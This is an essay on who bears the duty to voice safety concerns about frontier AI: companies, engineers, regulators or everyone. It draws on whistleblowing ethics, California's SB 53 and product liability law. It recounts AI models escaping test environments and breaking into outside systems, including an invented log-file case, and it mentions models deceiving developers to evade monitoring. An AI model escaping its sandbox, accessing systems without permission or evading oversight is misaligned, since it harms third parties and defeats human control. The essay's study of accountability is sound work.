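# Who Should Voice Safety Concerns About Frontier AI, and Whether the Duty Is Shared

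## What it means to have a duty to raise a safety concern

A duty to raise a safety concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is an obligation to tell someone who can act that an advanced AI system could cause serious harm. The concern may be about the system itself or how a company builds, tests or uses it, and does not have to involve breaking the law. People disagree about whether this duty belongs to the company that built the system, the engineers who work on it, regulators and outside testers, or everyone.

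Raising a concern is often routine, as when a tester writes up a failed test. Whistleblowing is narrower because it requires someone with inside access to disclose wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it. A member of the public who notices something alarming can raise a safety concern but is not a whistleblower, because they have no inside access.

### Frontier models and the concerns they raise

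The debate centres on frontier models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications. The models that count as frontier change quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models have long since overtaken both.

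A law needs a fixed threshold, and California set one in September 2025 with SB 53, a transparency statute. *California SB 53* (2025), the text archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training and later adjustments. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. In ordinary usage, the phrase means a company that trains the most capable models.

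Some concerns are about a model's dangerous abilities. A model may work exactly as its makers intended and still be able to give expert-level help in making a biological or nuclear weapon. SB 53 lists such help among the sources of "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage.

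Other concerns are about a failed safeguard. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but three of the four types listed in the statute require that harm has already happened. The other type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A safeguard failure that harms nobody may therefore be a serious warning sign that developers don't have to report under the statute.

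A company can also break its own promise. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a model without following the protocol in its safety policy, which may clearly pose a risk without violating any law. SB 53, which came three months later, closed part of that gap. It requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A promise made elsewhere, such as at a staff meeting, may still not be legally binding.

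The hardest concern to pin down is that development is moving too fast for anyone to oversee. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between AI's power and human control widening dangerously fast. This is a judgement about a trend, which can't be documented with a log file, and it fits poorly under a statute that protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger".

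### An engineer reads the logs

The following case is invented, although in July 2026 OpenAI agents under test did break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

An infrastructure engineer at a frontier developer keeps the training computers running, and her job description does not mention safety. While tracing a network fault, she finds log entries suggesting that a model under test has reached the internet from a machine that should have no outside connection. She does not know what the test was for or whether anyone authorised the connection.

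Four other people know part of the story. A safety tester knows that the test was supposed to run offline and noticed that the model answered one question with a fact too recent to be in its training data. A contractor who set up the network remembers leaving an exception open for a software update. An outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement saw an earlier version of the model look for ways around its restrictions. A member of the public who runs a small website has a record of strange automated requests from an address he cannot identify.

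Each fragment has an innocent explanation, but together they are strong evidence that the model escaped and accessed someone else's system. None of the five people knows that the other four have relevant information.

### Four claims that sound alike

If a friend tells the engineer that she "has a right to speak up", the friend might mean only that she *may* speak. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called this kind of right a privilege. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* explains, a person has a privilege to do something when she has no duty not to do it. Anyone has a privilege to pick up a shell on the beach, for example. Whether the engineer may speak therefore depends on whether she has a duty to stay silent, which would usually come from a confidentiality agreement. Law and morality can give different answers, since a contract may create a legal duty of silence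 that a grave enough danger morally outweighs.

A privilege protects her very little, because her employer could still be free to dismiss her for speaking. To have a right to speak *without punishment*, she needs what Hohfeld called a claim, which means someone else owes her a duty, here a duty not to retaliate. SB 53 creates a limited claim of this kind for a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That employee may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a danger arising from catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency rules. Journalists are not on the list of recipients. The developer may not punish the disclosure or use a contract to prevent it. The safety tester probably counts as a covered employee, but the infrastructure engineer probably does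 not and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Having permission to speak, or protection if she does, doesn't mean that the engineer *ought* to speak. A right to strike doesn't oblige anyone to strike, and the current and former AI company employees who signed a 2024 open letter for "A Right to Warn" could want that right without thinking that everyone must use it. It matters more in practice that the engineer may have a moral duty to speak but no legal protection when she does.

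Whether someone has a duty to speak up now is a separate question from whether she is *to blame* for keeping quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* makes the same distinction for groups, between what an agent can be expected to do about a harm and whether it deserves blame for causing one. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives the standard tests for blame. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission was among its causes and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so an engineer who closes the log file to avoid knowing what it contains cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

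Thompson illustrates compulsion with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not choose his options, but he is still answerable for choosing between them. An engineer who expects to lose her job for raising a safety concern is in a similar position. Her fear does not cancel her duty to speak, though it may reduce the blame she deserves for staying silent. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, largely avoids the word "responsibility" because it can mean either the duty or the blame.

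### Role duty and civic responsibility

A role duty is an obligation a person has because of their post or profession. In Schulz's example, a student Climate Society ought to organise a protest, so Aisha, a member, ought to get the permits, while her mother has no such duty. Some role duties are legally binding. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must act to protect a person whom a patient threatens with violence, even if that means breaching the patient's confidentiality. In the engineer's company, the clearest role duty belongs to the safety tester, whose job is to report the test results.

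A civic responsibility is an obligation that a person has as a member of society, whatever their job. In *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, de Haan and Schwenkenbecher (2024) describe a "Simple View" of such obligations, in which citizens as a body have a duty to build and support just institutions, and each citizen must do their part. It is hard for citizens to know what their part is, because they have no job description to consult, as a tester does.

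SB 53 places a duty to report critical safety incidents on frontier developers, whose business it is to know about them, but not on the public. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public may report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

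The infrastructure engineer fits neither description well. She saw the logs only because of her job, but monitoring how models behave isn't part of that job. If she ought to speak up, either her role carries duties that her job description doesn't list, or she has the duty as a citizen who happened to see the logs.

### Three ways to share a duty

When people say that several parties "share" the duty to warn, they may mean that each party has the full duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child's claim against abuse, which puts every other person under a duty not to abuse the child. Each person's duty does not shrink as the population grows. A duty to raise the alarm could work the same way. Once one person has told someone able to act, the others may have little left to do. Until then, each party is fully bound, and if they all stay silent, each has completely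 failed in its duty.

People can also hold a duty jointly. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, imagines five passers-by at a car crash. Two secure the site, one calls the police and an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None of them could have saved the driver alone, so if "ought" implies "can", none had an individual duty to save him. The group did not have the duty either, because five strangers with no way to make decisions as a body are not an agent. Schwenkenbecher concludes that the five hold the duty together, and that if such people stand by, each is at fault for failing to join in.

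People can have a joint duty only if they are able to act together, which requires a common goal and some belief that the others will contribute. Schwenkenbecher thinks humanity as a whole cannot meet this condition, and so denies that all people jointly have a duty to mitigate climate change. The five in the AI case do not meet it at first either, because they are unaware of one another. Schwenkenbecher also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Larry May that people who could organise themselves have a duty to do that first. For the engineer, that might mean asking others whether they have noticed anything odd.

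The duty may instead be divided into parts. In Schulz's Climate Society, which has a duty to hold a protest, Aisha gets the permits, Betty runs a social media campaign and Carlos paints the banner. The society's duty does not itself determine who does what, and a different division would have worked as well. Schulz compares this to a birthday party where the guests are together entitled to the whole cake, but nobody yet knows how much they will get. Some further rule has to assign the shares. A company's job descriptions provide such a rule, and a company, unlike the strangers at the crash, is an organised body that can plausibly hold a duty in its own right. But job descriptions can leave out a necessary task, such as watching the network logs for signs of an escaped model.

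Whether one person can hold the duty alone depends on what it requires them to do. The engineer can say "I saw this" without anyone's help, so each of the five could have that duty individually. Establishing whether the model escaped requires the combined knowledge of the engineer, the tester and the contractor, so none of them can have a duty to do it alone.

### The problem of many hands

Dividing a duty makes it easier to perform, but harder to tell afterwards who was responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a government decision, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson's 2017 chapter extends the problem to oil spills, bank failures and other damage done by large organisations, where "the profusion of agents obscures the location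 of agency".

Suppose the model in the invented case causes serious damage, and an inquiry asks each of the five people why they said nothing. The engineer assumed that a security team was watching the same logs. The tester thought one odd answer was too little evidence to report. The contractor had moved on to another client. The evaluator had promised confidentiality and had seen only an older version. The website owner did not know whom to write to. All five answers are true, and nobody seems answerable for the damage.

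Thompson resists that conclusion. He would examine each person's conduct separately, because blaming only the organisation condemns or excuses all its members alike. He would also be strict about excuses such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others, and no one is responsible. People who stay silent can make a similar excuse, "someone else will report it". It fails in much the same way, because if all five rely on it, nobody reports.

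He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. After an oil spill, it may be possible to name the people who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well even if no one can name the person who caused the environmental harm. Likewise, the description "someone saw an offline machine go online and did not ask why" identifies the engineer, which "the model caused harm" does not.

Thompson concedes that this has limits. Even after an inquiry has blamed each individual fairly, the total blame may be much less than the harm warrants. Niels de Haan argues in *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) that a group can be responsible for a wrong without having violated any collective duty, because its members' breaches of their own duties can produce a wrong for which only the group is responsible.

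Thompson argues that an organisation should name particular people in advance as overseers, accountable for finding and correcting flaws in how it works, so that everyone knows whom to hold to account next time. Overseers need enough independence to resist pressure and enough knowledge to see where trouble is likely, but these needs conflict because the best information often comes from friends on the inside. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more of them. He doubts that a general appeal to everybody would work: "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". That is a prediction about how people behave, and much of the case for or against sharing the duty widely depends on whether it is true.

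There are four competing views on who has the duty to raise safety concerns. The first is that the company has it, and acts through people it appoints for the purpose. The second is that each engineer and researcher has it personally. The third is that it belongs to regulators and independent evaluators, and the fourth is that everyone shares it, to different degrees.

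## The view that the company should speak, through people appointed to do so

Most people already think that if a mechanic at a carmaker discovers that the brakes fail in cold weather, he should tell his manager, and the company should tell drivers. On this view, a frontier developer has the same duty, and its engineers do their part by passing what they know to the people it has appointed to speak.

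### Why the developer

A frontier developer knows things about its models that nobody else can find out. Companies use their most capable models internally, often to help build the next ones, and outsiders see little of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists facts that outsiders would need and only the developer has, such as how long the models work without a human steering them and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

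The company can also act on what it knows. The engineer in the invented case can report that a test machine is online, but the company can disconnect it, stop the test and trace what the model accessed.

A company can answer for a failure in ways that an engineer can't, because it has money to compensate people and usually still exists after the staff involved have left. Giving it the duty also eases the problem of many hands. The website owner can complain to the company without having to work out whether the tester, the contractor or the engineer let him down.

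The company also profits from the risk, which seems a fair reason to make it pay for any harm. Profiting is a much weaker reason to rely on the company to announce the danger, since those profits may tempt it to keep quiet.

### The manufacturer's duty to warn

American product liability law already gives manufacturers a duty of this kind. Its best-known statement is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of the case law that courts often follow but don't have to. As the law firm Reed Smith (1998) explained, a manufacturer must warn users, and anyone else who could reduce the harm, of risks that are not obvious.

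One reason for putting such burdens on manufacturers is that outsiders can't inspect their work. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes the American judge Roger Traynor as saying that manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets and "ordinarily either inaccessible to or beyond the ken of the general public". Traynor was explaining why a manufacturer should pay for a defective product even when it had taken reasonable care.

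The duty to warn can continue after the sale. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, discussed in the law firm Riker's *After The Sale*, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may have to take reasonable steps to notify buyers of a danger it later learns of or should have learned of. A company therefore can't escape the duty by choosing not to look. *Revisiting the Post Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), from the law firm Wilson Elser, gives the usual rationale that manufacturers receive the new information and are best placed to pass it on.

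The Restatement sets four conditions for this later duty, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quoted them in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). The seller must know, or have reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the people to warn and reasonably assume they don't know about the risk. It must be able to reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

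The facts of *Jenks* also show how a company's appointed people can fail. In July 2003 a lawyer wrote to Textron, which made golf cars, on behalf of a family whose relative had died after falling off the back of one. The family wanted Textron to put a warning there. Textron's assistant general counsel, the sort of person a company appoints to deal with such letters, asked for more details but apparently didn't pass the information on within the company. Three years later Roderick Jenks fell off the back of a Textron golf car at a New Hampshire racetrack and was seriously injured. The court did not decide whether Textron had breached its duty, but it allowed Jenks's wife to put the evidence before a jury.

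### A model nobody has sold

These rules concern products that someone has sold. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that the Restatement makes commercial sellers and distributors liable. A model still in training has no buyers, and the website owner in the invented case may never have heard of the company that built the model.

If a court applied the four conditions anyway, the duty would fit this situation well. The developer has the logs, so it knows or should know that the model got out. If the logs show which website the model visited, the company can identify the owner, who doesn't know what happened. The owner could act on a warning by changing his passwords and checking for damage, and emailing him would be little burden on the company.

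A week earlier, the manufacturer's duty would have been a poor fit. Anyone with a computer on the internet could have been a victim, and they could have done nothing useful with a notice that some model might escape. But a government agency or a security team might have acted on it, and the Restatement's rule for warnings at the time of sale covers warning people who could reduce the harm. So the manufacturer's duty applies more easily to telling the victims of an escape than to warning the public that one could happen.

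Negligence law fills part of the gap. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes a general duty on everyone to take reasonable care not to harm people or property, which applies even if nothing has been sold. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes shielding developers from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models, would leave them liable if a model in internal use escaped and harmed third parties.

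Outsiders would struggle to prove what had gone wrong inside the company, so Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability law. Under this doctrine, an injured person can use the way a product failed as evidence of a defect without identifying the exact fault.

But negligence law compensates people for harm, so nobody has a claim if the model escapes and damages nothing. The developer may also be able to satisfy its duty of care by fixing the fault and telling no one. Product liability law does include a duty to warn, but that duty doesn't clearly apply to a model in training, so neither body of law clearly requires a warning. The moral argument for a warning still applies to such a model. A psychotherapist's duty to protect a threatened person, for example, doesn't depend on that person having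 bought anything from the therapist.

### Why a company would appoint people to speak

The engineer could easily be wrong. If she posts her log entries online, she may learn the next day that the contractor's exception was authorised and that the model had only downloaded a software update. An appointed safety team can question the contractor and the tester before saying anything. It can also compare the case with earlier ones, which someone who has seen only one log file can't do.

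False alarms can cause panic, and people may ignore the next warning. After AI companies reported discoveries in cryptography in 2026, the White House said that officials and the companies agreed that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post, 2026). A researcher who had worked on one of those discoveries would have been poorly placed to judge the threat as a whole.

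Even an accurate warning can cause harm if it reveals certain details. Charnock and colleagues point out that a description of a company's safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push its competitors to speed up. The researchers recommend publishing summaries and giving fuller accounts to regulators and trusted third parties, in some cases with a short delay before the public sees more.

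This has worked at least once. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic needed to know exactly what they were, but if Rein had published the details before Anthropic fixed the vulnerabilities, he would have shown attackers how to exploit them.

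### The case for confidentiality

In a statement on its policy for raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) says that employees may raise issues about safety, the law or company policy, but that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets. It says this ban is needed because its technology has implications for US national security. The ban is subject to the right to make protected disclosures, so employees can still take evidence to a government agency when the law protects them for doing so.

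Confidentiality can serve safety as well as profits. A rival or hostile government that obtained a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Confidentiality can also help people notice danger, because a company that expects its staff to publish whatever alarms them will probably tell them less, leaving fewer people able to see that something is wrong.

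The distinction is easy to apply in clear cases. The fact that a test model reached the internet is a safety concern, and the model's weights are a trade secret. The engineer's log file is harder to classify because it shows both the incident and the layout of the company's network. She can describe the problem without handing over the file, but then she may have no proof.

Confidentiality therefore gives the company a good reason to control who sees the details, but not a good reason to stay silent. Traynor's argument suggests that if secrecy prevents outsiders from discovering a danger, the company that benefits from the secrecy has a stronger duty to tell them about it.

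### What companies have promised to say

Developers have made some of their commitments in public documents. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Some developers also publish reports on the risks of particular models. For its Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered METR's questions.

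Companies still largely decide what these documents contain. SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for information on how a company has used its model. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose.

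In 2026 companies also began to report serious failures. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from tests and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, then hired METR to investigate. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Google and Meta reported incidents as well. These accounts embarrassed the companies and gave the public details it could hardly have obtained otherwise.

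The broadest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

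The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

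The accord fits this view closely, since it has each company appoint people to look for danger, but those people report to the board. None of the four layers Mascellino describes includes telling the government or the public, so a company could follow the accord fully without disclosing a serious danger to anyone outside it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements, but it could still matter in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans et al., 2025) argues that American courts rely heavily on industry standards when deciding what reasonable care requires, and it counts voluntary commitments among those standards. One practice it considers standard is having a plan to halt the development of a model that proves too risky. Many companies had published no such plan in 2025, and the paper suggests that they may already have been in breach of their duty of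 care. If that reasoning is right, a plaintiff could use the accord against a company that signed it but never hired an auditor.

### An interest in silence

The main objection to this view is that the company has a commercial interest in saying nothing, or in waiting until the news will do less damage. A warning can delay a product, frighten investors and invite lawsuits. The appointed speakers also work for the executives who have to meet the release date.

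OpenAI's conduct before the attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus reproduces the opening of a New York Times report. According to the Times, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures, and its models later broke out of their test environments.

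The two employees had done what employees should do under this view. They told people with the authority to act, and those people put the schedule first. It would be hard to blame that decision on a lack of information or a missing reporting line.

Defenders of the company's role can reply that law and audit should correct for the conflict of interest. The law can make a company pay for staying silent. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that plaintiffs can already use a manufacturer's internal safety reports to prove what it knew. The paper compares AI safety logs to the radio receivers that tugboats could carry in the early twentieth century. Once radios were available, tugboat operators had a duty to listen for storm warnings, even if most didn't. By the same reasoning, a developer with safety logs has a duty to act on them.

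If written warnings can become evidence, a cautious company might encourage its staff to write fewer of them. Courts can discourage this by holding companies responsible for what they should have known, as a New Jersey court did in *Feldman*. That works better for a danger that any competent developer would have found than for one that a single employee noticed and mentioned only in conversation.

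The law can also compel a company to speak before anyone has been harmed, because a company that wants to sell shares to the public must tell investors about its main risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the warning was very general, and the website owner could not have learned from it that a model had been in his system.

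An auditor can look for the particulars, but under the accord the company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. In September 2026 California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, which may help. Even a good auditor will usually find a problem after an employee has seen it, so the company's own willingness to speak still matters.

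### An interest in alarm

Many people suspect the companies of the opposite fault, exaggerating the danger because it helps them. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that critics can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture. A technology that could end the world sounds powerful, which is good for sales. A company that has issued warnings can later say that nobody listened. And if governments respond with expensive rules, the largest companies will comply most easily.

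Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September 2026, the same month he signed the accord. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for slower development, four paying chatbot users filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

Newton nevertheless thinks people should take the warnings seriously. The subtitle of his column *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026) calls the companies "lousy messengers" but says it would be "foolish to ignore them". This seems right, because a company can have a selfish reason for saying something true. That motive is a reason to look for other evidence, such as how much the warning harms the company's own interests.

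By that test, the warnings of September 2026 were more than marketing. OpenAI put off selling shares to the public, as NPR reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). It also paused training of its most capable models and held back its newest, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. But the sacrifice was smaller than it looked, because OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Basu reports.

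A wish to raise the share price also can't explain some of the warnings, which began long before Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He had been saying similar things since at least 2022, before Claude existed.

Both suspicions can be correct, but about different statements. A general warning that AI could one day be catastrophic does a company little harm and may make its product look impressive. A report that its own model broke into a named organisation last week is bad for business, and is the kind of news a company is most tempted to delay. Listeners therefore have more reason to trust a company's specific admissions than its general predictions, and more reason to worry about incidents it hasn't disclosed.

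People may not listen to a company even when it is sincere. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about the risk of AI systems that improve themselves and the world's lack of preparation. Within days Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted a harsher warning on the same themes. Newton credits Coxon's post, which had 159 million views, with bringing the subject to the centre of public conversation. Coxon had less authority than Pachocki and no company behind him, but was much harder to accuse of trying to sell something.

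## The view that each engineer and researcher has a personal duty

Coxon wanted other researchers to speak up too. According to Fortune (2026), his resignation post included a question to people at AI companies about whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He also asked whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway", or call for different conditions.

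On this view, each person who helps build frontier models has a personal duty to raise safety concerns. Telling the company is enough if it deals with the danger, but otherwise they may have to tell someone else.

### What the professional codes require

For decades, engineers have had written rules about voicing safety concerns. In the United States, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". An engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate", so telling her employer is not always enough.

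Working for a company doesn't exempt an engineer from these rules. The code forbids engineers to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts. According to a note, the code applies to individuals because real people set and carry out a company's policies.

The same code requires engineers to keep their clients' information confidential, which can conflict with protecting the public. NSPE's ethics board considered an engineer who had learned of safety violations in a client's building but had agreed to keep his findings confidential. The board decided that he had acted unethically by not reporting the violations to public authorities.

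The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a shorter rule. The *U.S. Codes of Ethics handout 2019*, from NCEES, the organisation that sets American engineers' licensing exams, gives the wording as of 2017. Members had to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public". This duty applied even if nobody had overruled them, but the rule didn't specify whom they should tell.

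The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has the ethics code closest to AI work. The code requires computing professionals to report any sign that a system could prove harmful. If those in charge fail to deal with the risk, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". People should assess the situation before they report, under the same code, because careless reporting can itself do harm. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* noted that the 2018 version calls for "extraordinary" care with machine learning.

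Under the ACM's rule, the infrastructure engineer in the invented case should report her log entries once she has reasonably checked them. The NSPE's rule about overruled judgement doesn't apply to her yet, because nobody has overruled her. None of the codes helps her much if her manager then does nothing. The "appropriate" authority for an unsafe building is usually a building inspector, but it is much less obvious who the authority would be for an escaped AI model.

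An AI researcher would also face little penalty for breaking these codes. American state boards can withdraw an engineer's licence for misconduct, but most AI researchers hold no such licence. The ACM and the IEEE can expel a member, but nobody needs to belong to either to train a model.

The societies also can do little for a member who obeys. *Engineering Ethics* describes Salvador Castro, an engineer at Air-Shields who found a serious flaw in one of the company's infant incubators. Air-Shields could have fixed the flaw easily and cheaply but chose not to, and it fired Castro when he threatened to tell the Food and Drug Administration. An IEEE society later gave him an award.

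The codes are therefore better evidence of what engineers think they owe the public than of what anyone can make an AI researcher do. The reasoning behind them still applies, because the public can't inspect a frontier model any more than it can inspect an incubator. But a researcher who came to AI from physics and never joined a professional society could fairly say that she never promised to follow any code. If she still has a duty, it must rest on something other than such a promise.

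### A duty to prevent harm

The best-known philosophical theory of whistleblowing is Richard De George's. He assumes that whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their employer some loyalty. But preventing harm to the public can matter more than loyalty if the harm is great enough.

De George thinks an employee *may* blow the whistle when three conditions all hold, which TU Delft lists in its online course material. First, the organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public. Second, the employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that he will do nothing effective. Third, she has tried the organisation's other internal procedures, or as many as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety.

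She *must* blow the whistle only if two more conditions hold. She needs to have, or be able to get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer. She also needs good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, with a chance of success that is worth the risk to herself.

The extra conditions reflect what happens to whistleblowers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* gives the example of Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator. The company's lawyers hounded him and his family, costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars. De George does not think anyone has to accept such treatment for a disclosure that will probably fail.

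When the infrastructure engineer finds the log entries, she should first tell her manager. If he says that the security team must already know, and nobody else in the company responds, she is permitted to go to the authorities, provided she has good grounds to expect serious harm. She probably isn't obliged to, because an impartial observer who saw only her log file couldn't rule out an authorised software update.

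The tester's odd answer and the contractor's memory of the open exception would make her case much stronger. De George counts evidence she can get as well as evidence she already has. If asking two colleagues would settle the matter, she can't excuse her silence by saying she had only a log file.

An escaped model could do a lot of damage while an engineer waits for replies. De George's theory allows for this by requiring her to try only as many internal routes as the danger makes reasonable, which in an emergency might mean one phone call.

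### A duty not to take part

Michael Davis, a philosopher who later served on the task force for the ACM's 2018 code, thinks the standard theory doesn't fit the facts. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, he complains of "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule". The standard theory makes whistleblowing a duty when it can prevent harm without asking too much of the whistleblower, but whistleblowers often suffer greatly. Some reveal wrongdoing that doesn't threaten the public with serious harm. Many fail to prevent the harm they warn about, so it is hard to see what good reason they could have had to expect success.

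Davis bases the duty on complicity, which means taking part in someone else's wrong. His theory applies to someone who belongs to an organisation voluntarily and learned what she knows through her work there. She must blow the whistle if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks publicly. She has this duty even if she doesn't expect speaking out to succeed, because its purpose is to keep her from taking part in the wrong.

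Under Davis's theory, whether the infrastructure engineer must go public depends partly on whether the company is knowingly doing wrong. If the escape was an accident and the executives have not yet heard about it, she has no such duty, even though the danger may be serious. But if the executives confirm the escape and decide to hide it from the website owner, she helps them carry on as if nothing had happened by keeping the computers running for their next test. Davis would then require her to speak even if she expected the public not to care, while De George would let her stay silent.

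The two philosophers would also disagree about a cook in the company canteen who overheard the executives. De George's theory could oblige him to speak if he could prove what they had said and expected people to act on it. Davis's theory probably couldn't, because the cook's work contributes so little to a cover-up.

Coxon's appeal resembles Davis's argument, since Coxon asked researchers to think about what they themselves were about to start. But Davis's theory fits Coxon's own case badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theory covers only current insiders, which leaves out Jeffrey Wigand, whom people usually call a whistleblower for exposing the tobacco company Brown & Williamson.

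Davis's view also seems to let a researcher end her complicity by resigning without telling anyone what she knows. A defender of Davis could reply that her code may still be running in the next model, so her work continues to contribute. That reply doesn't cover a researcher whose code the company has thrown away, although she may know just as much about the danger.

### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

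Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in each booster, and he had seen evidence that they worked badly in the cold. In July 1985 he wrote a memo warning a company vice-president that a failure could kill people.

On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the launch of the shuttle Challenger, he and his colleagues advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The next morning the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

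Boisjoly had warned both his managers and the customer, but he had not tried to reach the press or the crew. De George's theory would probably have permitted him to, since the possible harm was grave, his managers had refused to listen, and only hours remained before the launch.

It is harder to show that he had a duty to go to the press. The evidence linking cold to seal damage was incomplete, and it had just failed to persuade managers who understood rockets. He had little reason to think that calling a journalist that night could stop the launch.

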